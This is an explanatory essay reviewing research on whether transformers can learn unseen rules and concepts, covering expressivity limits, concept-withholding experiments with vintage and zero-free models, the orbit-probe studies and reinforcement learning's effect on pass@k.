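Transformers do worse when the answer is an unseen symbol, as in copying D after practice on A, B and C. In a simplified model with only attention, early training on the familiar symbols provably brings almost no progress on new ones once the model represents each symbol by a very long list of numbers. Giving each head a second extra number, which lets symbols pass through unchanged, removes this obstacle. Ordinary pretraining may partly have the same effect. A pretrained GPT-2 learned one template task better than a GPT-2 with random weights, and some of its heads had developed a strong tendency to match symbols with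 themselves.

On the scale of novelty, success at a template task is transfer. Every training example displays the relation, and only the symbols are new.

### A missing entry in a rule

In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained small transformers to predict how a row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes over time, but withheld part of the rule. A cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells centred on it are 1, and otherwise it becomes 0. The rule has eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells. Suppose training never scores the model's output for 111, which should be 1. The three most similar patterns, 110, 101 and 011, all give 0, so a method that relies on similarity predicts 0. Gray proves that nearest-neighbour voting and several other standard methods must fail in this way, whichever entry is withheld.

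Training still gave indirect evidence about the missing entry. The models predicted four time steps in a row and fed their own predictions forward, so a wrong value at a hidden cell caused mistakes at later cells that training did score. Eight of 80 runs recovered the entry within 50 passes through the data, and with 220 passes, 47 of 60 runs succeeded on patterns that had failed at first. On a related rule with wider neighbourhoods, all ten runs succeeded when the models predicted four steps, and none did when they predicted only one.

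This refutes the claim that transformers can only interpolate between similar examples. However, the data did determine the answer, since Gray confirmed that two time steps contain enough information to work out the missing entry by algebra. The result therefore bears on the second premise of the argument against scaling, where the open question was which implications of its data a training method can extract. Here, training extracted one that interpolation could not, but not reliably, and with the other seven entries visible.

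### What one pass cannot compute

Suppose someone shuffles five cups a thousand times and asks for the final order. A person would update the order after every shuffle. A transformer that must answer immediately can do only as many sequential steps of computation as it has layers, however many shuffles there are.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what such a model can compute. If the number of layers is fixed and its internal numbers have realistic precision, the model can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit of simple logic gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of gates. Researchers widely conjecture that the five-cup problem lies outside TC⁰, as *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) notes. As of August 2026, nobody had proved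 even that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The claim that a model with these limits cannot solve the five-cup problem therefore rests on a conjecture, though one that nearly everyone in the field accepts.

A model can overcome this limit by writing intermediate steps, because it can read its own earlier output. If it writes down the order of the cups after each shuffle, every step is easy. How much this helps depends on how many steps it is allowed to write.

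| Steps written for an input of length *n* | What a transformer of fixed depth can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About *n* | Also the five-cup problem and every other task that needs only a fixed amount of memory |
| Some fixed power of *n* | Every problem solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything that a computer can compute |

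The proofs make the transformer imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The model cannot store the tape, so it logs every move. To find the symbol the machine is now reading, the model adds up the past moves to get the current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what the machine wrote. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) likens each written token to a memory that the model carries from one step to the next.

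More layers can also help. Combining a thousand shuffles in pairs leaves 500, then 250, and ten rounds reduce the list to one. Doubling the list adds only one round. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that depth growing at this logarithmic rate lets a transformer decide whether a path connects two points in a network. Widening the layers is a poor substitute, because the width would probably have to grow faster than any fixed power of the input's length. Looped transformers get extra depth by running the same block of layers repeatedly. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) shows how a looped model can do part of a computation that a chain of thought would write out. It does not claim that loops can replace every written step.

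None of these limits concerns unfamiliar concepts. A model could represent the concept of a swap perfectly and still fail to track a thousand swaps in one pass. The theorems also establish only that suitable weights exist, not whether training would find them.

### Rules that training does not find

Training improves a model by small adjustments, so it needs early signs of progress. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a task that gives no such signs. The model receives a shuffled list of links between points. The links form either one large ring or two separate rings of *n* points each, and the model must decide whether two given points are connected. Anyone can solve this by following the links. But any *n* − 1 of the links look statistically the same in both cases, so a model that considers fewer than *n* links together does no better than guessing.

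The researchers call this property the globality degree, the smallest number of input pieces that together give some information about the answer beyond what counts of the symbols give. In their experiments, a GPT-2-style model with 10 million weights failed to learn the task within 100,000 training iterations when the rings had seven or more points. For models with up to 85 million weights, the amount of training needed also rose steeply as the rings grew.

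Abbe and colleagues prove that, for a variant with three rings, a transformer of practical size that starts from random weights will not get appreciably above chance in a practical amount of training. They conjecture that the same holds for every task whose globality degree grows with the size of the problem, and their experiments support this. A version of the theorem shows that the model still fails if it can write intermediate steps but isn't taught what to write.

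The model learned the ring task easily once its training examples included the right steps, which walk from point to point along the links. Each step depends on only about three earlier pieces of text. But a model trained on six-step walks failed on twelve-step ones, because it had also learned how long a walk should be. The researchers then made the model work out each step from only the question and its latest step. This taught it one operation it could repeat, and it handled the longer walks. With the same approach, models trained on sums of up to 10 digits added 18-digit numbers.

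*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves the more hopeful result that a transformer rewarded only for its final answer learns to reason step by step, provided that enough of the training problems are simple. In one experiment with chains of 12 links, a model trained on problems that needed at most four steps generalised to problems that needed up to 11. This is compatible with the ring result, because two connected points in the ring task always lie *n* links apart, so the model never meets an easy case from which it could learn to take a single step. Training that starts with easy problems can apparently substitute in part for showing the model written-out steps.

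### A claimed limit on logical reasoning

Dong, Jamnik and Liò (June 2026) make the much broader negative claim, in *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*, that no amount of data and training time can give a system full command of syllogisms. These are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, such as "all X are Y, all Y are Z, therefore all X are Z". By their standard, a system has to recognise the 24 valid forms among the 256 possible ones and construct a counterexample to each of the rest. Since syllogisms underlie more complex logic, they conclude that such systems cannot reach rigorous logical reasoning.

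The first of two arguments is that training data cannot separate all the valid forms of syllogism. "All A are B" and "all B are C" imply both "all A are C" and "some A are C" (the second follows because Aristotle assumed that the terms aren't empty). A language model divides a total probability of one among the possible next words, so it cannot give "all" and "some" 100% each. That is true, but these probabilities describe which word comes next. A model can still be certain that both conclusions are valid if someone asks about them one at a time.

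The other argument is that learning to recognise inputs conflicts with learning to reason about them. The main example is Euler Net, a network that reads premises as pictures of overlapping circles. Good image recognition fills in missing parts, so Euler Net sometimes added circles that were not there and drew conclusions from them. It scored 56% on randomly generated pictures. Repeated training on its own errors raised this to 97.8%, but it still made mistakes with half-drawn circles. Similarly, in language models, the meaning of the words can sway a judgment that should depend only on form. These examples show real weaknesses, but they do not show that training can never overcome them.

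Dong and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-nano on all 256 forms, asking whether the premises and conclusion could be true together. They used four wordings: ordinary words, double words such as "City_Socrates", single letters, and long random strings.

| Wording | GPT-5-nano: right decision | GPT-5-nano: decision and explanation right | GPT-5: right decision | GPT-5: decision and explanation right |
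|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 250 | 160 | 255 | 239 |
| Double words | 252 | 230 | 255 | 234 |
| Single letters | 250 | 226 | 251 | 236 |
| Long random strings | 247 | 222 | 256 | 231 |

GPT-5's decisions are less impressive than they look, because only 24 of the 256 forms are contradictory and a program that always answered "yes" would get 232 right. It therefore makes sense to grade the explanations, and GPT-5 got between 15 and 25 of them wrong even though its decision was right. However, its only perfect set of decisions came with random strings, where word meanings could not help, as one would hope from a model that applies a rule to unfamiliar symbols.

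Dong and colleagues go from these scores to a claim of impossibility by arguing that training stops at 100% accuracy, so a system that already gives the right answers can never learn the right reasons. But training usually minimises a finer measure of error than accuracy, and that error can keep falling after every answer is correct. Developers can also score explanations. Tests of two models cannot support a claim about all possible training, which would need a proof covering every architecture and every dataset.

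Boix-Adserà and colleagues' theorem about template tasks contradicts the idea that learning from data must fall short even in deciding which forms are valid. If each term is a single symbol, the 256 forms are 256 templates, each labelled "valid" or "invalid". The theorem then implies that a wide enough transformer can learn to classify them all, with any symbols, from enough varied examples. It does not cover constructing counterexamples.

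Language models have also produced proofs that meet the strictest standard of rigour available. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. An internal Claude model also proved Valiant's conjecture, which implies that no efficient shortcut exists for a certain calculation on tables of numbers. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that Lean confirms that the formal statement follows from its assumptions, but whether that statement matches the ordinary-language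 claim has to be checked separately. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, also has a Lean certificate.

Dong and colleagues could reply that the rigour comes from Lean, itself a symbolic program, and that the models may have made many false steps that Lean rejected. This is a fair point about where the guarantee comes from, but it limits their conclusion to networks that work without a checker. Human mathematicians also make mistakes, and nobody concludes from this that they are incapable of logic.

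### When an abstraction becomes necessary

A model rarely needs a new abstraction to express a solution, because with enough written steps a transformer can carry out any feasible procedure using very simple operations, as a computer does. The need arises in finding the procedure, where well-chosen abstractions can reduce the work as much for a learner as for the blind search described earlier.

Ten of 100 switches control a lamp, which is on when an odd number of those ten are up. Knowing any nine of the ten doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on, so a learner searching for the right group of ten has about 17 trillion to consider. If each example also shows a running result, with the effect of the first relevant switch, then of the first two, and so on, the learner can identify one switch at a time. Each step has at most 100 candidates, so 1,000 checks are enough. Abbe and colleagues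 found the same pattern in transformers, which easily learned tasks of this kind once the training data included the running result.

The puzzle's difficulty also depends on what the learner already knows. Someone who recognises it as a set of equations in odd and even numbers can usually solve it with the standard method for simultaneous equations, using little more than 100 error-free examples and no running results. The barrier that Abbe and colleagues describe applies to transformers that start from random weights and learn by gradual adjustment. A pretrained model whose training data included an algebra textbook may already have the abstraction it needs, and can write a program to apply it. The theorems therefore support the claim that some problems are out of practical reach unless the learner has the right intermediate concept, whether it invents the concept or gets it from someone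 else.

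## Experiments that withhold a concept from training

Researchers can test whether a model can come up with a missing concept by keeping the concept out of its training data and then giving it problems that need it. Because they choose the data, they know far better than any user of a commercial model what the training data leaves out. But few groups can afford to train a large model from scratch for one such test, so most of the models are small and lack the reasoning training that current commercial models get.

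### Arithmetic without zero

The study of zero by Zeng and colleagues controls the data most tightly. They generated random sums of two to four single digits joined by plus and minus signs, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. For testing, they reserved every sum with a 0 on the left or with 0 as its whole answer, and they trained the models on 10,000 of the others. The models read and wrote one digit at a time, so "10" was a 1 followed by a 0, and 0 appeared in training only as the last digit of longer answers like this.

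The Babylonians were in a similar position. They counted in sixties and used a mark to distinguish 3,601 (written 1, 0, 1) from 61 (written 1, 1), but they didn't treat the mark as a number. The origins of zero go back to about 1800 BC, and the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta defined it as a number more than 2,400 years later, in AD 628.

Some of the models learned English first. To keep arithmetic out of the English text, the researchers rewrote most numbers as words ("100%" became "one hundred percent") and then discarded any document that still contained symbols such as "+" or "=". They checked the filter by measuring the probability the models assigned to sums before any arithmetic training. The model trained on filtered text assigned sums a far lower probability than one trained on ordinary web text. The filter left in the everyday idea of nothing, since the text could still include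 "zero", "none" and "nothing left". The models lacked a rule for calculating with the symbol 0, which is only part of the concept.

All four versions of the model, which ranged from 800,000 to 124 million weights, learned the ordinary sums, but their accuracy on sums with zero showed no sign of improving over 50,000 training steps. The English-trained model learned to use zero once its training included some sums with zero. On average, it needed 48.5% fewer of these examples than a model of the same size not trained on English (95% confidence interval 41% to 56%).

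The faster learning fits Carey's idea that language supplies placeholders for concepts a child has yet to form, but a simpler explanation is possible. Pretraining also teaches a network general skills, such as matching and copying symbols, that would speed up learning on almost any task with sequences. Zeng and colleagues leave open which part of the language training helped. They could test this by pretraining another model on text that lacks words for "nothing", or on sequences that aren't language.

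### A missing idea or a failed extrapolation

To test whether the models failed because zero is a strange concept, the researchers repeated the experiment nine times, withholding each digit from 1 to 9 in turn. The hardest digits were 9 and 0, followed by 1, and the middle digits were the easiest. Strangeness doesn't explain why 9 was harder than 8, since both are ordinary digits. When the researchers switched to base 8, which has only the digits 0 to 7, the hardest digits were 0 and 7, so the difficulty moved with the end of the range.

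The mistakes help explain this pattern. For one run per digit, the researchers worked out which familiar number the model had apparently substituted for the missing digit when that digit appeared in a sum.

| Missing digit | Most common substitutes (share of these errors) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 (41%), 5 (35%) |
| 1 | 3 (59%), 2 (22%) |
| 5 | 6 (80%), 4 (9%) |
| 7 | 6 (89%) |
| 9 | 6 (53%), 5 (37%) |

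The model usually treated a missing middle digit as one of its neighbours, and a missing digit at either end as something nearer the middle. For example, reading 0 as 4 turns 2 + 6 + 0 into 12. The model did better at writing the missing digit than at reading it. When the right answer was 0, 59% of its errors were −1 and 12% were 1, so it often had roughly the right size of answer but not the symbol for it.

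Much of the failure is therefore a failure to extrapolate past the ends of a familiar range, so not all of it is evidence about inventing concepts. But the models also lacked an abstraction. The training sums included 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 6 = 11, which show that a final 0 is worth one less than a final 1. A learner that treated the digits as an evenly spaced sequence could have worked out from this how to add zero. The models apparently learned a separate meaning for each digit, without the general rule that connects them.

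Training did little to push Zeng and colleagues' models toward that rule, because they could misread a 0 at the start of a sum in any way without affecting their training score. In Gray's experiment with rows of cells, a wrong guess about the hidden entry caused later mistakes that training did score, and some transformers recovered the entry. Zeng and colleagues' experiment is a fair test of whether a concept appears unprompted, but it doesn't show what the same models would do if training rewarded them for having the concept.

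The two larger models that also failed, Llama 3.2 and Pythia, each have a billion weights and had already been trained on hundreds of billions of tokens or more of ordinary text, including mathematics. The researchers therefore gave them new symbols for every digit and sign, so that they couldn't recognise "0". These models had to connect an unfamiliar symbol to a number they had already learned, which is transfer rather than the invention of zero. None of the models could write out intermediate steps, and none was told that a digit was missing, though a person would probably want both kinds of help.

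### Python for a reader from 1930

Researchers can test the same question with a vintage language model, whose training text all dates from before a chosen year and so lacks the concepts developed since. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, drawn from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. These texts predate digital computers, so the researchers tested whether talkie and smaller models like it could learn to write programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s.

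They used HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The prompt gave the model a few finished Python functions as examples, followed by the first line and description of a new function to complete. Each model had 100 attempts at every exercise and passed if at least one was correct. This standard is generous, since a model that is right once in a hundred attempts on average has a 63% chance of passing a given exercise.

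The vintage models solved far fewer exercises than matching models trained on the modern web, although their scores rose slowly and steadily with more computing power. Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. The model copied the encoding line and changed the plus sign to a minus sign.

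Levine and colleagues suggest that this shows some understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model that mostly copies the line above, with an occasional random change, could also produce the minus sign at least once in 100 attempts. It would help to know how often the model made this change compared with other one-character changes. Ciphers and the idea of undoing an operation were familiar before 1931, so the reversal would be transfer. The model had to learn only the Python notation from the prompt, and it learned very little of it.

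The modern version of talkie has the same design and used the same amount of computing power, but its web data included program code. For that model, most of the exercises require only transfer or recombination. The gap between the two models therefore measures both the benefit of having seen code before and any difference in their ability to learn from examples.

The vintage model, talkie, also had worse text to learn from. Scanned pages of old books are converted to text by optical character recognition (OCR), which makes many mistakes. In controlled tests, models trained on raw OCR text reached 30% of the learning efficiency of models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Talkie still did about as well as its modern counterpart on basic language understanding and on handling numbers. It did worse on the wider set of standard tests,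 but leaving out questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the difference.

In *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)* (Sloan, 2026), the writer Robin Sloan says that a smart human from the 1930s could learn Python without any problem, whereas talkie can't, or "not really". He is probably right about the person, but that person would have a manual, explanations and a computer that shows whether a program runs, while the model had a handful of finished programs and no feedback. A better test of whether the model can learn Python would give it a short textbook written in the language of 1930 and add its first attempts and their results to the prompt.

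### Keeping the future out

Text written after a cutoff date can still enter the training data, because some old books have modern introductions and footnotes and some files are labeled with the wrong year. Levine and colleagues filtered their corpus for anachronisms, but talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, describe his legislation, and give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Training talkie to hold a conversation introduced another modern influence, because Anthropic's Claude models graded its answers and took part in practice conversations.

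How much a leak matters depends on the test. A few pages of physics from the 1940s could ruin a test of whether a model can discover something physicists worked out in the 1930s, but leaked text about the United Nations won't affect a test of whether it can learn Python.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more precautions. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion weights and learned from 54 billion tokens of English written between 1700 and 1913, almost all of it from scanned books. They removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and editors' credits, and built the model's vocabulary of word fragments from the historical text alone.

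Their instruction-following training had unusually strict rules for answers. Each example answer had to come from a passage written before 1914 and could contain only words from that passage, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". A program rejected any answer that broke this rule. The questions were less strictly controlled, since Claude Opus wrote the first thousand and people then checked them for modern knowledge.

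To check whether the cutoff had worked, Luo and colleagues measured how well the models predicted descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. They scored the predictions in bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one letter and a higher score means worse prediction. A model that gives each successive byte a probability of one half scores 1, and one that gives it a probability of one quarter scores 2. The historical models' scores rose for events after their cutoffs, while those of a modern comparison model, Llama 3.1, stayed fairly level across the centuries. Levine and colleagues found a similar rise for talkie, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s.

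This test can show that a model lacks most knowledge of the future. It is less good at ruling out a small leak, because a single leaked article would barely change an average over hundreds of events. Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly about individual events, which is a better way to find particular leaks. Anyone testing for a specific discovery would also want to ask the model about the facts and terms connected with it.

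TypewriterLM's cleaner data also gave it less to learn from. It got 43% right on an easy set of school science questions, compared with 56% for talkie and 77% for Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer weights than either. Luo and colleagues did not test TypewriterLM on inventions or discoveries, so their main contribution so far is a method for building and checking such models.

### The 1911 test

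At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed giving a machine all human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. He expects an AI system to pass within the next decade, according to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026). *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026), published in *Communications of the ACM*, proposes a similar test of whether AI can independently rediscover known scientific breakthroughs.

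The cutoff year determines how much the model has to invent. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces that he would later use. A model trained up to that year would have most of the ingredients, including the equivalence principle, which is behind the "jump" that Zahavy thinks language models can't make. Finding the right equations would still be an extraordinary achievement, but much of the work would be recombining known ideas. With a cutoff of 1900, the model would also have to come up with special relativity and the equivalence principle.

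Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, tried the earlier date with Machina Mirabilis, a model trained on text written before 1900. He prompted it towards quantum theory and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. It is apparently the model that Luo and colleagues list as GPT-1900, with 3.29 billion weights. The Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* describes the results in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), which draws on a report in *Nature*.

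Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal in a way that the wave theory of light couldn't explain. In one answer, the model suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses. This is close to the idea of light quanta, which Einstein used in 1905 to explain the effect. But the model didn't develop the idea, and most of its answers failed, sounding like physics of the period without connecting the observations.

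The answer about pulses is weaker evidence than it appears, because books from before 1900 discuss Isaac Newton's theory that light consists of particles. The model could have been repeating an old idea in a new setting. Hla also gave it the elevator thought experiment that led Einstein towards general relativity, so even if the model had derived the theory, it would have started from someone else's important insight.

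Graders who know the right answer can also give a model too much credit. Someone who has studied quantum theory will notice a sentence that resembles it, even if the model produced that sentence among hundreds of wrong ones and showed no preference for it. A scientist in 1900 could not have picked it out. A fair test should therefore require the model to choose its best hypothesis and derive a prediction that an experiment could check. Having many targets would also help. Levine and colleagues suggest several for talkie, including Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, a 1935 helicopter patent and a 1942 patent for photocopying.

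Small models that have only been pretrained may be especially bad at telling which of their guesses are good. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 318 million weights entirely on Classical Chinese, then asked it about things absent from its training data. Perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, was about 2.5 times as high for modern concepts in a classical style as for ordinary prompts, and 2.4 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones. Yet the model wrote confident, fluent answers whether perplexity was high or low.

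The model used phrases such as "I do not know" in 8.3% of its answers to familiar questions but only 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a convention in classical texts, where ministers claim ignorance before giving a detailed reply. The two percentages come from successive stages of a single training run, so the difference between them is only suggestive. The broader finding that these models don't reliably express doubt when they should is well supported, since it held for all eight small models the team tested. The models do contain a usable signal of surprise, which would matter if discovery starts with noticing that something doesn't fit, but they would need further training before that signal affected what they wrote.

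### Orbits without a law of gravity

Researchers can also withhold a scientific law while showing a model many examples of its effects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. The data included the planets' positions at regular intervals but no information about force or mass. The model predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit).

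Johannes Kepler could also predict the planets' positions, using ellipses. Newton's law of gravity explained those ellipses, and it also applied to tides and cannonballs. To find out whether the model had something like Newton's law, the researchers looked at how it learned new tasks from a little data. They called the method an inductive bias probe, where inductive bias means the kind of pattern that a learner tends to assume when the data leave room for several. For the orbit model, it worked as follows:

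1. The researchers listed what matters in Newton's theory, which is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. Together these make up the state.
2. They invented 100 small tasks. In each one, the right answer was a simple formula applied to the state.
3. They trained a copy of the model briefly on examples of each task, then asked it about orbits outside those examples.
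4. They compared its answers across all the tasks. If the model relied on the state, two orbits in nearly the same state should get similar answers in task after task, and orbits in very different states usually shouldn't.
5. They did the same with a simple learner that received the state directly, to show what a learner with the right theory would do.

The orbit model did badly. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

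The researchers then tested the model on Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. They showed the model 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then used a program that searches for formulas to find one that matched its predictions. In five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. In one of them, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. For the learner that received the state, the search found the correct law every time.

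The five formulas are good evidence that the model lacked a single law, but they don't show that it had five laws of its own. A program that searches for formulas will find some expression for almost any set of bad predictions, and a different expression for the next set. Vafa and colleagues say, more cautiously, that the model behaves as if it had built a different law for each sample.

The test is also harder than it looks, because a planet's path depends very little on its own mass. A pebble that started at the Earth's position with the Earth's velocity would follow almost the same orbit around the sun, but the force on it would be far smaller. Predicting positions therefore hardly required the model to infer the planets' masses, and the positions may not have contained enough information to do so. This could explain some of the model's errors across many solar systems. It doesn't explain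 the poor predictions within our own, where each planet's mass stays the same and only its distance from the sun changes.

The same probe gave similar results for the board game Othello. Transformers and four other kinds of network learned to choose legal moves about 90% of the time or more. For games like this, the probe comes down to two probabilities:

- respecting the state: how often the model gives the same answer for two games that have reached the same board;
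- distinguishing states: how often it gives different answers for two games that have reached different boards.

A model that always gave the same answer would score 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. The transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62 after learning to choose moves. A transformer with random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had not made the model more likely to use the board on new tasks. The models seemed to group boards by which moves were legal next, which was all their training required. They did much better on a very simple task, tracking something that moves along a line with only two or three positions.

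Every orbit in the training data followed Newton's law, but the data never stated it, so finding the law would have been a small invention beyond what the model had been given. Instead, the model learned to predict positions in ways that didn't carry over to forces. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says the team asked whether models had made this leap so far, not whether they could.

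### Kepler's way or Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, shows that a similar model can represent the force of gravity if researchers change how it receives the data. The study first examined the original orbit model, for which Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, like a word. Before training, the model therefore had no information that interval 3,000 was next to interval 3,001. It learned a rough map of space during training, but a circular orbit still came out as a fuzzy cloud of points. A model that can't measure distances accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on them.

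More data improves the map, but finer intervals make it harder to learn. In a simplified version of the task, the remaining error in the map was roughly proportional to *V*^1.33 ÷ *D*^1.15, where *V* is the number of intervals and *D* is the amount of data. With twice as many intervals, the model therefore needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

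As a result, when the model fed its own predictions back in, small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. The researchers fixed this by adding random noise to the positions during training, so the model learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. It then predicted orbits better than the version with intervals, but it still didn't represent the force precisely.

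The last change was to limit how much of the past the model could see. Newton's laws need only two positions to predict the next one. For a short time step Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. In the study's units, the acceleration is 1/*r*² and the time step is 0.2, so the bend is 0.04 when the planet is at distance 1 and only 0.01 at distance 2. A model that sees just two positions can't trace a long stretch of the curve, so it has to work out the bend.

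The researchers then used linear probes, which check whether a simple weighted sum of a network's internal numbers matches a chosen quantity.

| Positions the model can see | Match with the force (R²) | Match with the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the model apparently fitted an ellipse and continued along it, as Kepler might have done. With two, it represented the force, as Newton did. The data contained no mention of ellipses or forces, so both versions formed a compact description that nobody had given them. This counts against the view that transformers can only store examples. However, the networks were small and trained from scratch on one kind of data, and every example showed the same regularity.

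The Newtonian version relied heavily on what Liu and colleagues already knew about physics. They chose two positions because they knew the mathematical form of Newton's laws, and they probed the network for force because they knew what to look for. The network never wrote down an equation. The data were also simpler than in the original study, with a single time step and the same strength of gravity in every system. The researchers did not repeat the test of learning new tasks from a few examples, so it isn't certain that their model would have passed it.

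The version with 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because a fitted ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Developers who kept the model with the lowest prediction error would have kept Kepler's approach and discarded Newton's. This supports part of Zahavy's argument, that reducing prediction error does not by itself lead to the deeper theory. The remedy was a restriction that favoured a simpler and more local explanation, and it did not require a body or a new kind of network. A system that tried many such restrictions might find a useful one without being told.

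### From small models to large ones

Test results from a vintage model that is both small and trained on leaky data are hard to interpret unless researchers can rule out one of two explanations. If the model fails, it may just be too small, and if it succeeds, it may have seen the answer in training. Researchers can rule out leakage for talkie's Python programs, because a little leaked text from the 1940s could not have contained Python. Its one-line programs are therefore real but modest evidence that it learned some Python from its prompt.

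Hla's negative result is harder to interpret. GPT-1900 got 24% right on a difficult set of school science questions, about what guessing would give, since most had four possible answers. Some of the questions may concern things unknown in 1900, but a model at this level probably couldn't follow a textbook derivation of relativity, let alone discover one. Current frontier models have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, so GPT-1900's failure is weak evidence about their limits.

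A trend across several sizes is more informative than one score. The slow improvement in Python suggests that larger vintage models would do better, though it doesn't show whether they would ever get beyond one-line programs. The supply of historical text also limits how far researchers can follow the trend. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Zeng and colleagues report that the version of Llama 3.2 they tested, with only a billion weights, learned from up to 9 trillion tokens. There may not be enough surviving text from before 1931 to train a vintage model on that scale.

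Withholding a single concept is more practical, because most of the modern corpus can stay. Zeng and colleagues kept 45% of their documents after removing nearly all arithmetic notation, and withholding a narrower concept would remove fewer. A larger model trained this way could write out its reasoning, try a rule and check it against sums it had already learned. Such a test would be expensive, but it would help show whether a model fails because it lacks the concept or because it has no chance to work through the problem.

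## Whether reinforcement learning adds new procedures

Reinforcement learning lets a model try an idea and learn from the result, which most of the small models in the previous section could not do. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess this way from the rules alone and went well beyond human play. But a language model starts reinforcement learning with a huge stock of procedures from pretraining. If it scores higher afterwards, the training may have taught it new procedures, or may have made it more likely to use good ones it already had.

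### Many tries instead of one

To tell these explanations apart, researchers give the base model many tries at each problem. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* tries is right. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Levine and colleagues' Python test, for example, used pass@100. A large *k* brings out abilities that a single try would usually miss.

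Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of tries and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of tries and never solves B. Its average single-try score rises from 11% to 45%, which makes it more useful to anyone who wants one good answer. But with 256 tries at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, and the trained model would solve only A.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained with reinforcement learning, using six mathematics benchmarks as well as programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems with one try, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva mathematics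 benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9% ahead with 128 tries. In one training run, the single-try score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries fell.

Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems the models could solve. The base model reasoned validly at least once on 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model on 23. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a model is very unlikely to guess a program that passes every test.

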